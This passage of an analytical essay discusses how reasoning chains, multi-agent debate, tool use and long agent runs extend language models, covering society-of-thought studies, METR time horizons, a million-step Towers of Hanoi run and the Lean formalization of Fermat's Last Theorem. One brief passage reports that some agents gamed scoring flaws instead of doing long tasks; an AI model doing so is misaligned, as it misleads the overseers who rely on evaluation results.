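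The trees still rely partly on a language model, because eight of their features are GPT-4o's assessments of the arguments. Without those features, the gain was still 1.43 points. A bigger concern is that He and colleagues used the same predictions to choose a separate threshold for each of the six question sets and to measure the gain, so the true gain is probably smaller. With one threshold for all the sets, the largest gain was 1.08 points. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger judge might do better.

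The trees did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of their reversals were correct. A dissenter there can point to a specific slip in the majority's arithmetic. But even a perfect arbiter choosing among the final answers would have scored only 84.3%, up from the majority's 74.3%, because no model ended the debate with the right answer on the other 15.7% of questions.

### Checks from outside

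A check can help even when most of the voters are wrong, provided that its own mistakes have a different source. Aksu's odds law describes how much. Suppose a check accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones. Among the answers that it accepts, the odds of being right are

odds after = odds before × β/α.

An answer that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. Passing a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 9, to 13.5, or a probability of about 93%. Passing a second check of the same quality raises the probability to about 99%, as long as the two checks do not tend to accept the same wrong answers.

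A critic run on the same weights may accept most of the wrong answers, because whatever misled the character that wrote them also misleads the critic. If 60% of the answers are right, and the critic accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, only about 64% of the accepted answers are right. A second critic that accepts exactly the same answers doesn't raise that figure. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they graded models against another model's answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

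A proof checker or a program's test suite can reject an answer on which every character agrees, because its result does not depend on the model's beliefs. But tests may still contain the misconceptions of whoever wrote them. Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the days of a hotel booking, including the day of departure, and the model misreads the request as excluding that day. If the same model also writes the tests, they will check for the shorter count, and the wrong program will pass. A test that the user writes from a real booking would catch the error.

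## Are the voices inside one chain of thought separate characters?

People wrote prompts to create the sceptics and advocates in those debates, but reasoning models often write as if several people were talking without being asked to. For example, DeepSeek-R1 compared an ingredient in a chemistry problem to a similar compound, then wrote the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that exchanges like this help explain why reasoning models outperform other models. They call the pattern a society of thought, and think that longer chains alone would not bring the same gains.

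One character could write a chain of thought that reads like a conversation, just as people often argue with themselves on paper. Evidence that conversational writing helps therefore does not yet show that a chain contains several characters. Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether the chains are discussions among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion.

### Counting perspectives

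Kim and colleagues collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, assistants built on the same base models. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count instances of four behaviours in each chain. The table shows how much more common it was, in percentage points, for the reasoning models' chains to contain each behaviour more than once. The figures compare chains written for the same problem and adjust for length.

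| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another viewpoint or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between views | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour we would most expect from separate speakers. DeepSeek-R1's chains contained 3.2 conflicts on average and V3's contained 1.5, but the difference could be due to chance, and much of it may come from R1 writing more. QwQ-32B, however, showed much more conflict than its counterpart at similar lengths.

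Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each chain contained, filled in a personality questionnaire for each perspective and divided the text among them. It found five in R1's chemistry chain, including a planner, an expert who recalled similar reactions and a critical verifier. It found seven in R1's chain for rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The perspectives in reasoning models' chains differed more in personality and expertise than those in the other models' chains.

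These counts depend heavily on how Gemini was told to identify perspectives. Its instructions listed words such as "wait", "but" and "let me check", and shifts from calculating to verifying, as signs of a new perspective. By that definition, a student who does a sum and then checks it has two perspectives. A higher count may largely mean that reasoning models check their work more, which is widely accepted.

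Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test cannot show whether Gemini would find only one voice in the notes of a mathematician working alone.

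Language models used as judges can also get a trend backwards. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had experts and two language models label 60 sentences from an open model, OLMo-3, before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other model's labels roughly matched the experts'. Kim and colleagues' table is probably more reliable than the labels that reversed the trend, because Gemini's counts of the four behaviours agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. But even when raters agree on how often a text changes direction, that doesn't show how many characters are in it.

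### Amplifying surprise

To test whether conversational behaviour causes better answers, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model with 8 billion weights, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal numbers into thousands of components called features, many of which respond to something recognisable. One feature responded to words like "Oh!" that speakers use to express surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the texts that activated it were conversational.

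At each token, they changed the internal numbers h at one layer to

h′ = h + s·d,

where d is the direction associated with the feature and s is the strength of the change. They then gave the model 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which it had to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With no change it solved 27.1%. With s = 10 it solved 54.8%, and with s = −10 it solved 23.8%. Stronger changes in either direction, to 15 or −15, lowered accuracy.

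In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Before the surprise feature was amplified, it wrote a short paragraph and gave an expression that used 2.5, 1.5 and 3, none of which was available. With the feature amplified, it wrote a far longer chain of thought. It tried many combinations, often starting with "Wait" or "Another idea", and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The two accuracies are raw scores, so they include any benefit from trying more combinations, which is most of what a Countdown puzzle requires.

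Amplifying the feature also increased checking. On average, the model compared a result with the target 5.8 more times per chain, while conflicts between perspectives rose by 1.1 and shifts of perspective by 1.2. Only the last two figures are adjusted for length. In the puzzle above, the model refers to itself as "I" throughout, and the passage reads like one person who keeps noticing that an attempt has failed.

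The effect was also fairly specific to surprise. When Kim and colleagues instead amplified randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen non-conversational ones. Conversational features in general may therefore help a little, while the surprise feature helps much more, perhaps because surprise usually comes before rechecking.

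*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay that presents the study as its authors' own work, goes further and claims that conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard tasks. The steering experiment is good evidence of a causal effect in one small model on one kind of puzzle. For the large models, Kim and colleagues only analysed chains that the models had already written, and estimated statistically that social behaviours explained somewhat more than a fifth of the advantage.

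### Rewarding accuracy

Kim and colleagues then tested whether conversational behaviour would develop without being rewarded. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion weights, on Countdown for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Right answers earned 90% of the reward and the correct format earned the rest. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer exchanges, conflicts between perspectives, checking and backtracking all became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation barely increased.

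Gemini identified two personas in a chain that the model wrote after 120 training steps. One tried combinations, and the other made comments such as "Again, no luck." Kim and colleagues take the word "we" as a sign that the personas recognised themselves as a group. But mathematicians writing alone also say "we", and this chain switches between "we" and "I". The puzzle was to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The model ended by suggesting that this might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) works.

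Reinforcement learning can also greatly improve reasoning without this vocabulary. Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the models still used the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. Similar openings such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it. Many of these base models were from the Qwen2.5 family, like the one Kim and colleagues trained.

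Models mostly seem to pick up "wait" from text. OLMo-3's use of the word rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training whose data included written reasoning. Later reinforcement learning multiplied the rate by about 2.5. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to start sentences with "Wait" and then rewarded it for correct answers. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. So a conversational style that grows during reinforcement learning may be one the model already had, and a model can lose that style and still improve.

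These results concern words, and a model can revise its reasoning without writing "wait". They are compatible with the increase in questions and conflicts that Kim and colleagues found, but they make it less likely that reinforcement learning on accuracy generally leads models to produce a group of speakers.

### Dialogue or monologue first

In their last experiment, Kim and colleagues gave small models examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. Some models learned from 500 dialogues between two to four invented thinkers, each with a personality and an area of expertise, and others learned from single-voice solutions to the same problems. Both sets of examples reached the right answers. The table shows accuracy on Countdown during the reinforcement learning that followed.

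| Model | Training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogue models improved faster at first, but it is unclear how long their advantage lasted. Kim and colleagues write in the main text that these models reached a higher final accuracy, but they write in the caption to the learning curves that both groups eventually converge. The Qwen model that had seen no examples also caught up eventually.

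The two sets of examples also differed in more than the number of speakers. One problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112. In the dialogue, one thinker wrongly rules out the pair 8 × 2 and 8 × 7, another objects, and the first admits the mistake. In the monologue, the thinker considers that pair straight away and gets 72. Such dialogues give a model examples of noticing and correcting an error, which is useful in Countdown whether or not a second speaker makes the correction. Researchers could isolate the effect of a second speaker by adding a comparison with monologues in which a single voice makes and corrects the same mistakes.

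For the Llama models, Kim and colleagues merged the thinkers' lines into one block of reasoning so that the two kinds of example would be similar in format and length. The dialogue models still did much better at step 150, so the benefit apparently does not depend on giving each speaker a separate, labelled turn.

In another experiment, models were trained on Countdown dialogues before reinforcement learning on a different task, judging whether political claims were true. They again improved faster than models trained on no examples. But this experiment had no monologue group, so the dialogues may have helped only because they were worked examples.

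### What "wait" marks

If "wait" marks checking, it should appear mainly after mistakes, whereas a second speaker might use it wherever two views differ. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and looked for the word in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" 74% of the time when there was an error and 25% when there was none, compared with 47% and 20% for the base model. These results fit a single author who rereads each line and has become quicker to suspect a mistake.

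However, some of the apparent disagreement marked by words like "wait" occurs after the model has settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared sentences written before and after that point, in three models and on three sets of hard questions, and found that sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" were common in both groups.

Models can also check their work without sounding like people in conversation. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, prevented two small reasoning models from writing any of about thirty words, including "wait", "hmm", "oh", "I" and "we". The models could still verify and revise their answers in plainer sentences. The larger model, with 7 billion weights, improved on three of four tests, including one broad exam where its score rose from 38.7% to 41.5%. Its score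 on school mathematics fell slightly, from 91.2% to 89.5%. The smaller model did worse on both mathematics tests.

Yu and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from shorter chains finishing in time. Their result is still compatible with the steering experiment. Amplifying the surprise feature changes the network's internal state, which can trigger a new round of checking. Banning "oh" only removes a word, so the network can still start the same check another way.

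### Looking for personas inside the network

A chain might contain characters that its wording does not reveal. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for them in the internal numbers of four open models. They chose eight personas based on the stages of problem solving, such as a planner, a solver, an explorer, a verifier and an arbiter who commits to an answer. For each persona, they prompted the model to behave that way and then to avoid behaving that way. The difference between its average internal numbers in the two conditions gave a direction v. At every token of a chain, they measured how far the network's internal numbers a pointed in that direction:

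score = (v · a) / ‖v‖,

where v · a is the inner product and ‖v‖ is the length of v.

A persona that interprets the question scored highest at the start, the explorer and solver were active in the middle, and the arbiter scored highest at the end. But one person solving a problem also goes through these stages. Herrmann and colleagues call this pattern of scores a "polylogue" and stress that the term does not imply separate agents or voices.

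The directions also overlapped considerably. The four models scored between 1.9 and 3.7 on a measure that would be 8 if all eight directions were equally independent and close to 1 if they were nearly the same. The solver and verifier directions, the most natural pair for an internal debate, were among the most closely aligned. Some of the overlap may come from the similar prompts used to find the directions.

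The scores also gave little information about the personas in particular. They predicted whether an answer would be right, but scores from eight random directions did about as well. Only two of the four models had scores that matched the persona another model assigned to each paragraph better than a fixed ranking by frequency did. When Herrmann and colleagues strengthened or weakened chosen personas at particular points in the chain, three models improved by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points and the fourth fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. With 504 questions per model, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

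### Telling several characters from one

So far, a single character that questions and checks its own work could explain all of these results. Evidence for several characters would have to show that each voice keeps its own beliefs and manner from one appearance to the next, which is how readers can tell the characters in a play apart without speaker labels. If one voice is a separate sceptic, a doubt it raises early should return when that voice does, unless something in between has answered it. If a single character is considering alternatives, the doubt should affect its next calculation as much as its next check.

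Researchers could test whether the voices are separate characters by giving one of them a false belief. For example, they could edit a checking passage to include a wrong formula, then let the model continue. If the checker is a separate character, the mistake should reappear mainly in later checking passages. If there is only one character, the mistake should also appear in the calculations, or the model should correct it everywhere. The second result would be weaker evidence than the first, because all the voices read the same text and separate characters could persuade one another.

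Researchers could also look inside the network by training a probe on ordinary conversations to tell whether two passages have the same speaker, and then applying it to chains of thought. They would need to test the probe on one person's written working too, to make sure that it doesn't mistake a change from calculating to checking for a change of speaker. Such a signal is possible in principle, since some open models represent an assistant's messages differently from a user's. The models that Kim and colleagues trained on labelled dialogues would be a good place to start, because their chains mark where each speaker is supposed to start and stop.

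## How far do long runs with tools and many agents extend the model's reach?

A chain of thought, whether in one voice or several, ends when the model gives its answer. In a long run, the model often writes only its next action, such as a command for the scaffold to carry out. The run can last for days, with many copies of the model working at once.

### Notes, helpers and outside results

An agent that works for days writes far more than its context window can hold, so it saves notes, programs and partial results in files and opens them again when it needs them. The window still limits how much the model can read at once, but not how long a calculation can be. The weakness of this method is that the agent can't use earlier work that has left the window unless it saved that work and opens the right file.

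Several agents can divide the work, which saves time and keeps each agent's context short, but this doesn't help with steps that must happen in order. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

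According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but they have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

A long run can also use results that the network did not produce. In the early trials described at the start, GPT-4 wrote that it had run a program when it had no way to run it. An agent with a working tool gets the program's real output. It can apply SHA-1 to a text 500 times by writing a few lines of code and running them. The same calculation may be too deep for a single pass, and a written chain of steps would have to get every bit right.

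### Computation and evidence

Some outside results save the model a calculation, and others give it information that it could not have calculated. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases with identical symptoms, and 70% of patients with these symptoms have the first. A doctor who knows only this can do no better than to always name the first disease and be right 70% of the time. More doctors or more hours of thought would not improve that accuracy, but following a blood test that is correct for 95% of patients with either disease would raise it to 95%.

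In general, if E stands for everything an agent has observed, its chance of being right cannot exceed

max P(x | E), taken over the possible answers x,

however long it thinks about E. Finding the prime factors of a 300-digit number is the opposite case. The number determines its factors, so the evidence is complete and the only obstacle is the work. Most questions lie somewhere in between. A model's first guess is often well below the best that its evidence allows, so thinking helps up to that limit, and only a new observation can raise the limit.

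A program's output usually counts as computation, because it follows from the code and the input. So does a proof checker's result, which follows from the axioms and the text of the proof. An unlimited thinker would learn nothing new from either, but a limited one gains a lot, because these tools are far more reliable than its own arithmetic or judgement. A web search, a laboratory measurement or a user's reply to a question is evidence. An error message can be computation, if it points to a slip that careful reading would have caught, or evidence, if it shows that a server behaves differently from its manual.

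Software suits long runs partly because an agent can test a program in seconds. A drug trial takes years, however fast the agent is.

### Errors over many steps

More steps also give a run more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Voting at every step helps. With three independent attempts, the majority is right with probability

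0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 99.97%,

so 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. But this works only if the attempts make different mistakes, and characters on the same weights often make the same ones. The table includes a case in which one error in ten is common to all three attempts.

| Method at each step | One step right | 100 steps right | 1,000 steps right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
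| Vote of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% | 74% |
| Vote of three, one error in ten shared | 99.88% | 88% | 29% |
| Vote of three, identical errors | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

When one error in ten is common to all the attempts, adding voters cannot remove those errors. Even a vote among a thousand attempts would then complete 100 steps only about 90% of the time.

A check that rejects wrong answers improves the odds of finishing a long run much more than a vote does. The agent can try again until an answer passes, so a step with a success rate of p takes 1/p attempts on average, and a mistake delays the run instead of ruining it. Without a check, a model that is right 10% of the time has a one in a thousand chance of getting three steps right in a row. With a perfect check, it could complete any number of steps, averaging ten attempts per step.

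The assumption that a single mistake is fatal is also too strict for most real work. An agent that sees a test fail can go back and fix the program, even if it made the mistake an hour earlier.

### A million moves without a mistake

Some tasks allow no mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses one, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, to test how long a run can stay free of errors with voting at every step. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves did well up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

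Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to name the next move and the resulting position, which a program passed to the next call. No call had to read the history of the run, so the prompt stayed equally short throughout.

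For each move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If there are only two candidates and the right one comes up with probability p, waiting for a lead of k votes selects it with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote selects a wrong move about once in a billion times, and the run solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. With one attempt per move, the run would almost certainly fail within the first ten thousand moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each vote added to it makes a mistake about a thousand times less likely.

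The method depends on dividing the task into very small pieces. If each call made 500 moves with 99% accuracy on each move, fewer than 1% of calls would be free of errors. By the paper's cost formula, reaching the same reliability would then cost more than a hundred times as much as it does with voting on single moves.

The system solved the puzzle without error. It decided most moves within a few votes, although one move took 18 rounds. In a preliminary trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two independent sets of answers were never wrong on the same move. Over the full million moves, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Answers that were too long or in the wrong format often came from confused reasoning, so the program discarded them, which removed some of the shared errors.

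All of this tests how reliably a model can carry out a known procedure. The strategy in the prompt works for any even number of disks, and a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle directly. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution, and studied execution. Voting would not have helped if the strategy had been wrong, because every call would have followed the same instructions.

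They also tried a version in which the agents divide up the problem themselves. Some agents propose ways to split it into two simpler parts, and others vote on the proposals. The paper reports promising early results on multiplying long numbers. It leaves open whether important problems can be split this way and whether agents can find the split at a reasonable cost.

The experiment also gives little support to the idea that agents need rich characters. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately avoided human-like roles and assigned each agent a single disk move.

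### Tasks that take a person a week

METR's time horizons measure performance on less repetitive work, with tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent gets tools and attempts each task six times. Its horizon is again the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they show that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish, called the time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year. When Astra had to answer without reasoning, testers estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 60 to 160 times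 as long. The tasks were different, so this ratio is only a rough measure of what written reasoning, tools and many steps add to one model.

A horizon of a week refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. This person is new to the project, such as a freelancer, and doesn't already know the code.

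Nor does it mean that an agent can reliably do any task of that length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an example from a METR report of May 2026, where the horizon was about 12 hours for a 50% success rate but only about 1.5 hours for 80%. If the agent had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its success rate would halve with every 12 hours of task length, and it would still be 80% at

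12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 3.9 hours.

The lower figure suggests that length alone does not explain the failures, but the comparison is rough because METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, also suggest that length is not the only cause. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mostly on the tasks with mixed results.

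Long horizons are hard to measure. The previous task set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Metavert also reports that METR judged at least 16% of the successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. METR looks for such cases because agents sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work.

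Two reanalyses support the trend more strongly than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons rose by 28–47% when failed human attempts were included, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

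*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a task's difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Agents do worse when a program cannot score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The tests do not distinguish between two possible explanations. An agent working on such a task gets no error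 messages when a draft is bad. Models may also have had less training in judgement, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The most impressive long run so far comes from mathematics, which offers the strictest checks. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the cubes of two positive whole numbers never add up to the cube of a third, and the same is true of all higher powers. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete version for the proof checker Lean. Dozens of agents running one Claude model wrote it in 11 days in August under the direction of one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

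The agents followed three mathematicians' simplified account of Wiles's argument rather than discovering the proof themselves. They built on Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs, and adapted 106 files from two existing projects on the theorem. But published proofs skip many steps that Lean requires, and much of the theory the argument uses did not exist in Lean. The agents proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

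People contributed little mathematics during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, as when Peng wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

Their larger contribution was the scaffold. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with colleagues including members of DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of statements, each linked to the smaller statements it follows from. An agent can split a statement into parts, prove one that is ready, or search for a result that another agent has already proved. Each task has a clear beginning and end, and agents already cooperate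 well on tasks of this kind.

The agents also checked one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, after an agent objected to a second lemma, the reviewer who had approved it rechecked its argument and found that it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side. Copies of one model can evidently catch one another's mistakes, at least when one does a calculation that the other skipped.

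These reviews saved the agents from wasting time on false lemmas, while Lean made the result trustworthy. An agent could still propose a false lemma, but Lean rejects every attempted proof of one, so the lemma stays open and nothing that depends on it counts as proved. If the agents had written 29,511 proofs without a checker, and each proof had a 99.9% chance of being right, about 30 would have been wrong.

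A checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted because of a bug. Anthropic also checked its own proof with nanoda, a separate reimplementation of Lean's core in another programming language, and nanoda accepted every step. Another tool confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's theorem.

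The agents were poor at estimating their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major part of the argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They also repeated a lot of work. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

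In November, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions.

| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 (one lead and 999 helpers) |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written by the model | About 6 billion tokens | About a third as much |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh as long |
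| Coordination | Prove2Me | An ordinary database and a shared code repository |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None, apart from automatic reminders of the time left |
| Starting material | The final statement, Mathlib and existing projects | Mathlib, 60 statements to prove, their definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run |

The second run shows that the agents no longer needed a specialised platform. It is weaker evidence that they could plan the work alone, because the list of 60 statements already divided the proof into milestones, and finding good milestones was part of the work in the first run. The second run also used a newer model, so the table does not show how much of the saving came from having more agents.

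Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a long-term project to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, called the proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The agents carried out an enormous plan whose main ideas were decades old, although they had to find many of the smaller steps themselves.

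### A tree of people who consult copies of themselves

The million-move puzzle and the Fermat proof were both divided into pieces that a model could manage. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had asked how far this approach can go. He used the term "capability amplification" for the problem of combining many calls to an agent into a system that can do more than the agent can alone. He wanted to build powerful AI out of weaker parts that people could trust.

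His best-known thought experiment is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question. She can pass smaller questions to copies of herself, who have an hour each and can consult further copies. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree of copies has four levels below the first person, 11,111 people work on the problem. She can also wait for one answer before asking the next question, so the copies can carry out long chains of dependent steps as well as work in parallel.

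Such a tree can be far more capable than the people in it. Suppose the question is whether a player can force a win from some position in a board game. A person who knows only the rules lists the legal moves, asks a copy about each resulting position, and reports a win if any of those positions is lost for the opponent. People given a finished game just look at the board. Nobody in the tree needs to understand strategy, yet the first person's answer is always correct. Noughts and crosses takes about 550,000 people, but chess would take more people than there are atoms in the observable universe.

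A tree whose depth is polynomial in the length of the question can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A single chain of thought of polynomial length can solve only the problems in P, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class. But the tree may need exponentially many people. So limited thinkers can play any such game perfectly if every step is right and there is no limit on the number of steps.

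If each of the 11,111 people in the tree makes a mistake once in a thousand answers, the tree will almost certainly contain at least one mistake, which may spread to the top. Christiano therefore paired capability amplification with reliability amplification, which turns an agent that occasionally fails into one that fails much less often. The simplest method is to ask several copies of the agent and take the majority answer. With three independent copies at every point in the tree, the chance that any majority answer is wrong falls to about 3%.

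As with the votes discussed above, this works only when failures are occasional and independent. Christiano treated questions that make an agent fail nearly every time as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. One possible remedy is to break such a question into parts that no longer trigger the failure.

He also considered whether there might be an obstruction, a level of ability that no combination of weaker agents can reach. Missing knowledge is the clearest example. People who know no French cannot translate a French letter by consulting any number of copies of themselves, unless someone gives them a dictionary. A less obvious obstruction could arise if nobody in the tree could see how to divide the problem or recognise a good answer.

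Because large trees take too much work to run, Christiano proposed training a network to give the tree's answer immediately. The trained network then replaces the people in a new tree, and the process repeats. He compared this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which searched many moves ahead and then learned to predict the result of its own search. Each round changes the weights, so the process does more than run the same model for longer.

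### Wei Dai's doubt

Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and AI safety, doubts that language models can reach arbitrarily high ability through iteration alone. His impression is that even after training on nearly everything people have written, they do not reason well enough for that. AI companies rely mainly on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards instead, which he takes as a sign that he is right. If he is, the problem could be specific to language models. It could also come from human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked either, or from reasoning itself, in which case no thinker can improve without limit through iteration alone.

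The companies' choice is fairly weak evidence for his view, since reinforcement learning may just be cheaper. The Fermat proof does not settle the question either. The agents' shared map of statements looks much like Christiano's tree, and with it they did far more than one of them could do in a short run. But Lean rejected every bad proof, and the model had presumably already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. A better test would be to have a base model answer questions in a tree, without an outside checker, and see whether its answers keep improving as the tree grows.

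One reply to Wei Dai was that language models definitely have a fixable fault, but that the available evidence would limit HCH anyway. Reasoning helps a thinker use the information it has, but cannot replace information it lacks. Observing something also often takes much less effort than working it out. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, so better reasoning about today's measurements cannot predict the weather on a particular day next year. This objection applies much more to science and business than to mathematics, where the axioms already determine what can be proved.

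The same reply pointed out that reinforcement learning is itself a kind of amplification. The model finds an answer slowly, and training then makes it find such answers faster, much as Christiano's network is trained to imitate the tree. Another participant agreed, but added that the model first needs a sense of which paths are worth searching. They thought the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming could teach that sense up to about the human level and somewhat beyond, but not without limit. The sense matters in the chess example because a tree of beginners plays perfectly only by examining everything, whereas a strong player knows what to ignore.

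Another reply was that copies in a tree share only text, so they lose the intuitions that a person develops over months of work on a problem but never writes down. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat, in which the agents lost track of the project, are consistent with this concern. Better records can make up for part of the loss. On the tenth day of the successful run, an agent finished a step in just over two hours that had been expected to take weeks. It explained that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise".

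## Does the character exceed the model?

One set of weights produced every line the Fermat agents wrote, but no single pass through those weights could have produced the proof. Whether the agents did more than "the model" can do depends on what "model" means. Shanahan describes a language model as the core component of an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude, but people often call the whole agent a model.

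| What "the model" means | Can a character exceed it? |
| --- | --- |
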